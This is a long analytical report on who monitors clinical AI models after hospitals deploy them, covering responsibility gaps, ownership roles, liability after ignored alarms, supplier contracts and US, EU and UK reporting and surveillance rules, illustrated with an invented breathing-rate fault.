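Suppose the monitoring system at the invented hospital raises an alarm at the end of the fourth week because flagged patients have dropped from 19 a week to 13, and nobody investigates. The technical owner assumes the wards are quiet, the clinical owner assumes an engineer is looking into it, and the new form keeps filling in normal breathing rates for another four weeks. In that time, about 24 more patients don't get the clinical alert they should have, and about seven of them deteriorate. Clinical alerts normally prevent half of such events, so the hospital could probably have prevented three or four.

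Both owners had a duty to find the fault and protect patients until someone fixed it. Somebody also has a duty to tell the patients, their families and the hospital's board what happened, even if that person had no part in the failure. Legal liability is the obligation to pay compensation or face another penalty. A hospital can have one of these obligations without another. For example, if a patient would have deteriorated even with a clinical alert, the hospital may owe no compensation, but it still has a duty to explain the failure to the patient.

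There was no warning to ignore for the 24 patients who missed a clinical alert before the alarm. Whether the hospital failed them depends on whether it should have had a check that would have found the fault sooner, such as a count of breathing rates of exactly 16.

In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. Agyei uses "accountability vacuum" to mean a gap in how organisations assign and carry out these responsibilities, and stresses that the law may still apply when such a gap exists.

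### Interviews with 21 experts

Owens and colleagues, who reported the six months of wrong laboratory results, interviewed 21 experts about who maintains medical AI after launch. Ten worked in clinical informatics, five worked in AI law or ethics, three were computer scientists, and three were clinicians.

Most interviewees described monitoring as ad hoc. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic medical center said that nobody there was monitoring anything about five years earlier, so they began by checking once a year. Staff at another large health system compared a tool's overall performance with the published figures after putting it into use. Some described drift thresholds and tests on patient subgroups, but said these were mostly things they would like to do.

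Limited checks also seem common elsewhere. Most US hospitals that monitored their models in 2024 lacked continuous drift detection, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

When Owens and colleagues asked who should do the monitoring, interviewees often named somebody else:

- A computer scientist said it wasn't a machine learning researcher's job to make sure that deployment was going well.
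- Computer scientists also doubted that IT departments could do it. One called them "too busy keeping the lights on".
- A legal expert compared relying on physicians to catch AI errors to sending a whole soccer team off the field except the goalkeeper.

The computer scientist who ruled out researchers concluded that hospitals may need to create a new, well-paid role, because no existing group was a natural fit. Keeping people in it could be hard. One informaticist described training junior engineers who then left for better jobs and took their knowledge of the models with them.

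Owens and colleagues call the result a "responsibility vacuum", in which many professions help to introduce AI but nobody takes on the work of maintaining it. The interviews are good evidence that such gaps exist, but they can't show how common the gaps are. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, and every interviewee did some academic research. The job categories don't include hospital IT staff, so the study may have missed the people best able to describe an IT department's capacity.

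The researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan at any interviewee's institution. Mayo Clinic's radiology team and Stanford Health Care have both published such a plan, so a large hospital can create one if it decides to pay for the work.

### Whether hospitals benefit from not knowing

Owens and colleagues also argue that the lack of monitoring may be strategic. They draw on the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who holds that institutions can keep themselves ignorant when knowledge would threaten their interests. If a hospital never measures a model's performance, it has no record of failures that a patient or regulator could use against it.

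The interviews give some support to the claim that hospitals benefit from not knowing whether an AI model has caused harm. A legal expert explained that such harm is hard to prove, partly because patients were already ill when they arrived. Without monitoring data, a patient may never learn that a model was involved.

The interviews are much weaker evidence for the other claim, that hospitals avoid monitoring because of this benefit. Interviewees said that people in the field know about drift and bias but press ahead because they don't want to be "left behind". One described a meeting where colleagues asked why anyone cared so much about bias in the models. These accounts show that institutions put speed ahead of safety. But none of the quoted interviewees says that a hospital avoided monitoring to escape liability, and that part of the argument rests on McGoey's theory and related research.

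A shortage of money and staff could produce the same neglect. One interviewee working on AI governance said that health care does a poor job of ongoing monitoring in general, which suggests the problem is wider than hiding AI failures. Researchers could test the two explanations by offering hospitals monitoring that someone else pays for. If cost is the obstacle, hospitals would probably accept. If they fear what they would find, many would probably refuse, or accept only on condition that nobody keeps the results.

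### Arguments for and against reporting to both groups

Routing each anomaly report to an engineer and a clinician could help close the gap in accountability. The most certain benefit is that the hospital can later establish who knew what and when, provided the system logs when each person received the report, replied and finished their task. Logs can also help identify whom to tell about a fault. Duke's Scout records every use of a saved instruction, along with the response, its citations and any feedback. Yeh and colleagues report that this lets the team identify affected users when a defect emerges.

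The two groups also know different things. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a model's output, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The breathing-rate fault required both kinds of knowledge.

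A second recipient can also catch the first one's failure to respond. An engineer who has traced the fault to the form will want to know what the wards have been told, so will notice if the clinical owner hasn't replied. This works only if the two have separate tasks that depend on each other. In the opening example they didn't, so each assumed from the other's silence that the work was under way.

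The main objection to shared reports is that they could leave no one accountable. A computer scientist interviewed by Owens and colleagues recommended assembling a team from many groups so that, if a decision turned out to be wrong, "you can all share the blame together". The interviewee was defending the inclusion of patients and nurses in difficult decisions, which is reasonable, but sharing the blame for an ignored alarm could mean that nobody has to explain the failure.

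Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, found a similar problem in interviews about a model that predicts postpartum depression. Everyone wanted accountability, but they disagreed about who should be accountable. Developers and health professionals mostly thought that no single person or organisation could be responsible. Patients expected the health system or their own clinician to make sure the model was safe, and they cared most about who would help them if a prediction was wrong. One developer said the clinic would be liable, as for any misdiagnosis, and one health professional insisted that somebody had to own the model. The participants saw only a mock-up of the model, so their opinions don't show which arrangement works, but they do suggest that a hospital can't rely on people to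 divide up the responsibility by themselves.

Sending reports to clinicians can also overload them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is inadequate when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, receive too many outputs, or have too little time to question them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price argues that the current system relies too much on individual clinicians to review each AI recommendation safely. Price is concerned with recommendations about patients, but a clinical owner who also receives anomaly reports has even more to review.

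Finally, a report can oblige someone to act without giving them the power to do so. A clinical owner may recognise that a model is dangerous but have no authority to turn it off. The Dutch clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for responding to AI errors. Gaube and colleagues therefore include authority in their description of an overseer's role. In their clinical example, the people responsible can change where the hospital uses the AI, suspend it, and require an update or retraining.

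Reporting to both engineers and clinicians almost certainly produces a better record, but it may not produce a faster response. In Hardeep Singh's study of imaging results, clinicians were more likely to leave a notification unopened when it had also gone to somebody else. Reporting to both is worthwhile if each owner has a different task and enough time and power to complete it. Otherwise, the hospital will mainly have a better record of its failure to respond.

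### One director or shared ownership

Clinical laboratories in the United States have a different solution, which a clinical informaticist described to Owens and colleagues as a model for AI. Under a federal programme, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), each laboratory must check locally that a test works, even if the FDA has approved it. The laboratory must appoint a qualified director, who can delegate tasks but must document how staff validate and oversee the tests. Inspectors also visit. This description comes from the informaticist, who was working with colleagues to promote the approach.

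If there were a single director, that person would have to explain an ignored alarm. In the opening example, the director could not say that somebody else was looking into the alarm, because the director would be responsible for checking that somebody was.

But appointing one person is not enough. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes research that found three styles of governance. In one, a single person decides whether to implement a model, without consistent requirements for evaluating it. If that person is careless or leaves, nothing else protects patients. Laboratory directors work under requirements for qualifications, reports and inspections, so a hospital that copied only the job title would lose most of the benefit.

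An AI director would also have less control than a laboratory director. The laboratory's equipment and staff are largely in one department, while the deterioration model depends on the laboratory, the nurses who record vital signs, the team that designs electronic forms, and perhaps an outside supplier. A laboratory can also test an analyser with samples of known concentration, but the model can't be tested this way because a patient's outcome isn't known in advance. For each model, the director would still need an engineer and a clinician to find and judge faults.

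The two approaches therefore fit together fairly well:

| Role | Duty after the breathing-rate alarm | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical owner | Find the fault and list the affected patients | Access to the log, and the right to have the form corrected |
| Clinical owner | Warn the wards and arrange follow-up | The right to restrict or suspend the model |
| Director | Check that both have acted, and explain any failure | The right to reassign staff, overrule either owner and stop using the model |

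*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a similar combination of a named clinical owner and a committee with clinical, technical, safety and legal expertise. It also argues that the hospital remains responsible for oversight when a supplier provides the updates.

Duke divides ownership by what each group controls. Clinicians write and evaluate their own instructions for Scout, while a central team runs the shared software. When Yeh and colleagues reported their results, users had run 752 saved instructions 15,322 times, and two of those instructions had completed central review for organisation-wide use. Yeh and colleagues recommend more review for instructions that reach more people. This saves effort, but a rarely used instruction can still do serious harm, so every instruction needs an owner who will respond when a user reports an error.

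A director could also keep the list of owners up to date. A hospital with 20 models needs 40 owners if nobody holds two roles. If one in five leaves or changes jobs each year, eight roles will need a new owner. Unless someone updates the list, reports will eventually go to people who no longer work there.

### Evidence from live monitoring

No study appears to have compared a single director with shared ownership, and the wider evidence on monitoring is also thin. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of what happens to clinical AI after development. Of the 628 records they screened, 18 studies met their criteria, and only some of those followed a model in live use.

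The others included simulations, tests on data from other hospitals, and interviews about governance. One of the 18, the Amsterdam blood-culture study, produced live predictions but hid them from physicians, so it could show whether the model stayed accurate but not whether staff would respond to an alarm about the model. The direct evidence came mostly from rich countries and disproportionately from radiology. None of the 18 was a prospective trial of an intervention, so none could show that a particular way of assigning responsibility protects patients.

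El Arab and colleagues find recurring signs that monitoring needs an owner, an escalation route and enough staff to act. They present these as patterns in a mixed body of research, not as proven standards. Their review covered only peer-reviewed articles in English, so it may have missed good monitoring that hospitals described elsewhere or never published.

The field was in a similar state two years earlier. Of the 39 sources that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations.

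### The report that none of 12 deployments had clinician oversight

Yesil (November 2026) makes a much stronger claim in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Yesil bases this on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing.

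That conclusion goes beyond the finding. A study can fail to report oversight because none existed, because the study ended soon after launch, or because the researchers were interested only in accuracy. Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the 12 studies or what it counted as a formal mechanism.

The sample is also small. Even if 22% of all deployment studies reported such a mechanism, about one in 20 random samples of 12 would contain none. Some deployments do have continuing clinician oversight. In the NHS skin-lesion service, a dermatologist reviewed every case that the AI marked for discharge. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system that combines live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring and cost tracking. Its authors believe they are the first to report such a combination,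 which suggests it is still rare.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that governance after deployment exists but is incompletely specified and unevenly carried out. This more cautious conclusion fits the available evidence better than Yesil's headline does.

### Who does the work and who pays

Monitoring takes staff time that hospitals often leave out of their budgets. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews tools for tasks such as documentation and scheduling. It cites a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. At a government hospital in Southeast Asia, departments had to update a chatbot's content on top of their existing work. The hospital shut the chatbot down after 14 months because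 few people used it and it overlapped with other systems.

Time saved by AI doesn't automatically pay for monitoring it. A system that drafts nursing handovers at three Taiwanese hospitals saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month, but those hours were spread across many nurses, a few minutes per shift. The hospitals would have money from those savings to hire an engineer only if they reduced overtime or changed staffing.

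Monitoring can still be worthwhile. UW Health uses an ambient scribe to draft clinical notes. After a template changed, documentation accuracy for diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. Weekly reviews and dashboards were already in place, and the monitoring team found the problem, redesigned the template and trained users. Wang and Wang warn against expecting an effect of this size elsewhere, but the case shows that someone needs time to correct a fault as well as find it.

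Small hospitals have the hardest time because some costs hardly fall with size. To have an engineer and a clinician available at any hour, with nobody on call more than one week in four, a hospital needs four of each, whether it has two models or 20. A rural hospital may not employ even one data scientist. A legal expert told Owens and colleagues that developers watch how well a model works at a large academic health system but have no idea how it performs at a community center in southern Idaho.

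Several small hospitals could share an engineering team while each kept its own clinical owner. Wang and Wang consider regional sharing an option, provided the hospitals agree on funding, data, escalation and accountability. Otherwise, each hospital may assume that the regional team is watching its model, and the gap in accountability will remain. A hospital that can't arrange round-the-clock cover could also let the nurse in charge suspend the model at night, and could avoid using it where a few hours' delay would be dangerous.

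### What a supplier's contract should settle

When a hospital buys a model, its technical owner may be unable to examine or change it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that procurement decisions cover access to data, software versions, updates, auditing, and responsibility after an adverse event. For the deterioration model, the contract could require the supplier to:

- give notice before every update and keep the previous version available;
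- let the hospital keep the inputs and scores for each prediction;
- answer urgent technical questions within a fixed time;
- help investigate possible harm to patients.

Wang and Wang add that contracts should cover how the hospital gets its data back, keeps its records and continues to care for patients if it stops using the product. A supplier with the only copy of the logs could control the evidence about its own model.

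A contract can determine whether the supplier must reimburse the hospital after a claim, but it usually can't take away the rights of an injured patient, who never signed it. Small hospitals may have little power to negotiate, so a standard contract agreed by a group of hospitals could help them more than advice to negotiate harder.

### How an ignored alarm might affect liability

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which a hospital logged a monitoring alarm about a clinical AI model and then ignored it, so any prediction of the outcome has to rely on general legal principles. In the United States and England, a patient suing for negligence generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to meet a reasonable standard, and harmed them as a result.

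The log would matter most to the second of these. If it showed that both owners had received the breathing-rate alarm and done nothing for four weeks, the hospital could hardly argue that it didn't know. A hospital with no monitoring could make that argument, but a court can also ask what it should have known. As more hospitals monitor their models, having no monitoring will become harder to defend. Ignorance may therefore protect a hospital less than Owens and colleagues suggest.

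Proving that the delay caused harm could be more difficult. The log would help identify the patients, but clinical alerts prevent only half the deteriorations among flagged patients. On average, then, an alert would have had a 50% chance of helping each of the seven patients who deteriorated. A patient usually has to show that an alert would more likely than not have helped, and 50% falls just short of that. The case would then depend on the patient's own records, such as notes of worsening breathlessness that a doctor could have treated in time.

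The claim would often be against the hospital, since employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work. How the two owners divided their tasks might then matter more to the hospital's own investigation than to the patient. The supplier could also be responsible. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has proposed distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The proposal isn't law, and the association represents physicians, who have an interest in sharing liability with others. Existing legal duties of manufacturers and hospitals could also affect a claim.

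A log can also protect staff. Most monitoring alarms may turn out to be false, and after an injury, the one that was real will look more obvious than it did at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording enough to reconstruct what happened, without documenting everything out of fear of being sued. When the technical owner decides not to pursue an alarm, one line that gives the reason, rather than just "closed", might be enough: "Flagged count down for four weeks, inputs checked by ward, no fault found, repeat on Monday." If the fault emerges later, the hospital can use that entry to see what the owner checked and judge whether the decision was reasonable.

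## What regulators require of manufacturers and hospitals

Suppose a patient dies after the faulty breathing-rate form kept a clinical alert from being raised. The hospital has to work out which of its staff should have acted, and it may also have to tell the manufacturer or a regulator. Whether it must report depends on the country, the severity of the harm, and whether the law treats the model as a medical device.

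### What a US hospital has to report

Assume first that the invented deterioration model is a product that the FDA has cleared as a device. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the hospital's duties, which are binding:

| What happened | Whom the hospital tells | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death that the device may have contributed to | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days after becoming aware |
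| A serious injury that it may have contributed to | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days after becoming aware |
| A malfunction that did neither | Nobody, though it may tell the FDA | None |

The hospital also sends the FDA a yearly summary of its death and injury reports. A suspected link is enough to require a report, so the hospital would have to report the death even if it couldn't show that a clinical alert would have saved the patient.

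Most anomalies belong in the last row. The new laboratory analyser caused extra clinical alerts but no known injury, so the hospital had no legal duty to share that report.

Manufacturers have wider duties and must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. They normally have 30 calendar days to report, but only five working days if they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

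Manufacturers must also evaluate every complaint to decide whether it is reportable. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in, among other things, a device's performance, safety or reliability. A hospital with no duty to report an anomaly can therefore oblige the manufacturer to evaluate it by sending a report. The wording may matter, because "The model gave low scores to breathless patients" alleges a deficiency, whereas "Is it normal for flagged patients to fall by a third?" may not.

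### What the FDA's database misses

The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites research showing that manufacturers file almost 97% of all device reports and that nearly a third of reports arrive late, mostly by more than six months. Of the reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, 98% concerned five devices, and most described the error only as a "malfunction". A hospital therefore learns very little from finding no reports about its own model.

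The dominance of manufacturers matters because they can't see problems with how people use a device, which hospital staff are in the best position to notice. Another study that Price cites found that most reported AI problems were technical, but problems with use were four times as likely to harm patients.

The form also leaves out useful information. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) told the FDA that the form's categories cover malfunction, injury and death but nothing specific to AI. It suggested adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a hospital treats. With these fields, an analyst could search for every report of a shifted laboratory input.

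### Models outside the device rules

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device if clinicians can independently review its recommendations. Scheduling and billing tools are generally outside the definition too. Hospitals also build models for their own patients, and these rarely go through FDA review. If the hospital had built the deterioration model itself, it would have no outside manufacturer to notify, and it might be unclear whether the device reporting rules applied. State rules on patient safety events could still require the hospital to report the death.

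ECRI, the patient safety organisation, has warned Congress about proposals to exempt more decision support tools, especially tools that give a single recommendation. It points out that the FDA's recent guidance on which tools are exempt creates no enforceable duty to explain how those tools work. ECRI's *AI resources* describes a separate federal proposal that would remove more than half of the certification criteria for health record software, including requirements on decision support.

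Before buying a model, a hospital should therefore ask whether the supplier has registered it as a device. If not, the contract may be the only thing that obliges the supplier to investigate an anomaly.

### The FDA's work on real-world performance

By December 2026, the FDA had not imposed a general duty to monitor AI devices continuously. It can order a manufacturer to collect data on a marketed device under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* notes that the agency calls this authority limited and lacks the staff to use it much more widely.

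Most of the FDA's other work in this area is research and consultation. In September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance after deployment, including how to detect drift, combine human and automated monitoring, and use clinical outcomes when updating a model. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme on detecting changes in inputs, monitoring outputs and finding the causes of changes in performance.

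The FDA aims to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and to draft advice on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency has received hundreds of comments and still has to develop a policy on generative AI. Guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers usually follow it because it indicates what the FDA will accept.

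### ECRI's contract and reporting network

The FDA has hired ECRI to help measure how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, disclosed the contract on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) announced it formally on 3 December. Schabacker said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build an evaluation framework, but Health Data Management reports that he did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals.

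According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), participating hospitals will form an advisory group, with recruitment open until March 2027. ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from deployed devices and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. If the hospitals start collecting data only after recruitment closes, results are unlikely before spring 2028. Yesil calls this a nationwide system that monitors performance in real time, which goes well beyond the framework Schabacker described.

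Hospitals can use ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that dates from 1972. In August 2026, ECRI extended it to errors and malfunctions involving AI, including those caught before they reached a patient. The network also accepts reports about tools that aren't regulated devices, such as ambient scribes.

ECRI also investigates each submission and tells the sender what it found, whereas the FDA's reporting rules don't entitle a hospital to an explanation of what went wrong. If ECRI identifies a safety risk, it issues a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Reporting to ECRI is voluntary and doesn't replace a report that the law requires.

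ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate how common errors are, but it is notable that so many people in these jobs were unsure whether they had seen one.

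### What a shared registry could add

A registry would collect routine performance data from many hospitals, including those that haven't noticed a problem. Under Paragon's proposal, hospitals using the same device would share anonymous summaries with each other, the manufacturer and the FDA, and the registry would warn them about outliers.

Pooling helps most with rare failures. In the earlier example, one hospital would expect one or two reports a year about missed patients with pacemakers, and ten similar hospitals would expect about 13. But the registry could reveal the pattern only if its summaries recorded who had a pacemaker, because a summary only by age and sex would hide it.

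### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers of AI devices to monitor them. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner if there is a death or a serious threat to public health.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act adds duties for providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and for deployers, such as hospitals, that use it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that an AI device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

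Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. A device manufacturer can build this into the surveillance it already does. Some of the data will have to come from hospitals, since a provider can't tell on its own when a hospital introduces a new form or analyser.

Article 26 covers the hospital's side. As adopted in 2024, it requires a deployer to:

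- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and pass relevant information to the provider;
- suspend the system if using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay;
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

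These duties begin much earlier than a US hospital's. The hospital in the breathing-rate case might have to suspend the model and contact the authorities as soon as it realised that breathless patients were getting low scores, before anyone had died.

None of this was yet binding on hospitals or manufacturers in December 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules for separately listed uses, such as prioritising emergency calls, apply from 2 December 2027. According to Khan and Saeed, the new regulation lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, so the overlap between the two may shrink.

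A hospital that builds a model for its own use is exempt from many requirements of device law if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It must still review experience from clinical use and correct problems. A hospital can also take on a manufacturer's role without building a model. If it gives a general-purpose language model a medical purpose, such as triaging patients, it may become the provider of a high-risk system and have the provider's duties as well as its own. Its duties would be far lighter if it used the same model to draft administrative letters.

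### Duties in the United Kingdom

Great Britain's current surveillance rules for medical devices came into force on 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to plan surveillance, collect data on devices in use, and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases. Hospital staff can report voluntarily through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but the rules don't require hospitals to report. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

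Rules specific to AI are still taking shape. The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on how to regulate AI in health care, but its advice isn't binding in itself. The radiologist Hugh Harvey argues in *Sharp focus* (2026) that the UK, EU and US all spent 2026 moving oversight from approval towards real-world use. He expects conditional authorisation and monitoring duties to benefit patients, but only if governments enforce and fund them. So far, the shift is clearer in plans than in duties. The main new measures of 2026 in the EU and the US were a postponement and a contract to develop a framework.

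### Getting approval to change a model

A manufacturer may need approval before correcting a regulated model. In the US, it usually asks the FDA to find the new version substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Small losses in performance can accumulate this way. If each of five updates lowered sensitivity by two percentage points and the FDA accepted each as equivalent to the last, the fifth version's sensitivity would be ten points below the original's.

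A manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make them, and how it will test their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. In Price's example, a plan for a system that helps clinicians assess skin lesions could let the manufacturer extend the system to smartphone cameras that meet set specifications. The plan could not let it sell a version for patients to use by themselves, because that would change the intended use.

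The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), doesn't require manufacturers to use these plans. Few did in 2024, according to a study that Khan and Saeed cite. The FDA hasn't authorised any device that changes its own parameters.

A drawback of these plans for hospitals is that an update can arrive without new FDA review, and the manufacturer may have tested it on data from other hospitals. A sensible contract would require the manufacturer to give the hospital a copy of the plan.

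The EU AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for it in the original one, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. Khan and Saeed interpret "substantial" to include any retraining that alters documented, clinically relevant performance. Under that reading, a provider might leave a drifting model uncorrected to avoid another assessment. A hospital that substantially modifies a purchased model could also become its provider, so it should check with the supplier before recalibrating one.

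### Whether every model needs monitoring

Supporters of universal monitoring argue that AI often fails without anyone noticing. Few manufacturers publish surveillance plans, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests that for most devices, use on patients is the first real test of whether they help. Price describes calls for continuous monitoring from the World Health Organization, the National Academy of Medicine and the Coalition for Health AI. A system that relies on staff reports will miss problems staff can't see, such as the six months of wrong laboratory results.

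Critics object to the cost of monitoring models everywhere they are used, though they don't deny that models fail. Even the World Health Organization acknowledges that labelling real-world data will require significant investment, and Price notes that insurers rarely pay for monitoring. The AHA warns that some rural hospitals haven't adopted AI because they lack the staff to oversee it. Paragon, a market-oriented think tank, argues that expensive rules would delay useful devices and widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals.

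Paragon would monitor only devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. It defines unpredictability as giving different outputs for identical inputs. Devices that adapt to new data would periodically undergo their original tests again, at increasingly long intervals if they stayed stable. The registry would be used to monitor the real-world results of devices with built-in randomness, such as those based on language models.

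The definition leaves out some of the most common failures. The deterioration model always gives the same score for the same inputs, so Paragon would leave it to ordinary device safety processes. Yet it failed when the laboratory changed its analyser and when the form filled in normal breathing rates. Repeating the original tests wouldn't have revealed these faults, because the original test data don't contain them. The proposal allows tests on hospitals' own data only for the devices it selects, and there may currently be few of them, since the FDA hasn't authorised any device that adapts by itself.

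The AHA wants monitoring to depend on risk, which is a better criterion. It also wants suppliers to be responsible for the integrity of what they sell, partly because hospitals can't look inside many models. That is reasonable for faults in the model, but a supplier may have no way of knowing that three wards have started using a new form. The AHA represents hospitals, which would benefit from moving the work to suppliers.

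Its proposal to exempt decision support tools is harder to defend, because an exemption based on legal category could exempt a high-risk model. The letter argues that extra requirements may be impractical for a tool that a hospital plans to use for only six months, but a serious fault could occur in that time.

Recall data give each side some support. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 devices, of which 60 accounted for all 182 recall events. This favours targeting, if someone can identify the risky devices in advance. However, about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, when there is little experience to base a selection on. Recalls also include only faults somebody found, so they don't show that the other 890 devices worked well.

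The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because some kinds of monitoring take much more work than others. Suppose a hospital has 20 models. For each one, software can count runs, check units and track the share of patients flagged, with little extra work after setup. Linking predictions to outcomes and reading cases might take ten hours per model each month, which is 200 hours for all 20 models or 40 for the four riskiest. It makes sense to run the software checks on every model and reserve the slower work for the riskiest. Concept drift could still go unnoticed in the other 16, so each would need an occasional check against outcomes, perhaps once a year.

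### Using monitoring data to improve care

Price argues that participants in this debate overlook a second use for the data. Safety monitoring checks for performance below a baseline, but the same records could help hospitals raise the baseline. If a model works unusually well for one group of patients, other hospitals could learn from it, but a safety system is not designed to report it.

The idea comes from the learning health system, which the US Institute of Medicine described in 2007. Such a system records what happens to patients, works out what helps, and changes care accordingly. The last step is often the hardest because it means retraining staff or buying equipment. Price thinks AI could make this step easier, since an update can change the recommendations that clinicians already receive. But he rejects training language models on new hospital data every day, because nobody would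 have validated the changes.

Epic's Cosmos is a similar commercial system that pools de-identified records from participating hospitals and shows clinicians the predicted outcomes of similar patients. Only Epic customers that contribute data can use it. Price wants a broader system and sees an opportunity in the FDA's work on real-world performance. If hospitals and manufacturers have to build a way to share evidence of failures, adding evidence of success should cost relatively little.

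Accounts of how staff made a model useful are harder to share, because software can't extract them from a log. Price suggests grants, common reporting standards, or payments from Medicare and Medicaid on condition that hospitals report what worked. Price doubts that hospitals would stop innovating if they had to share their methods, because they mostly improve their systems to solve their own problems, and fitting a model into local work is relatively cheap. One estimate put the cost of validating and integrating a kidney model at $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it from scratch.

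A more serious problem is that effective treatment lowers a model's measured positive predictive value. A registry that ranked hospitals by this measure would place a hospital where nurses prevent half the deteriorations among flagged patients below one where nobody responds to alerts. Along with the performance figures, hospitals would need to share accounts of how staff responded to alerts, which are among the most valuable data but the hardest to collect.
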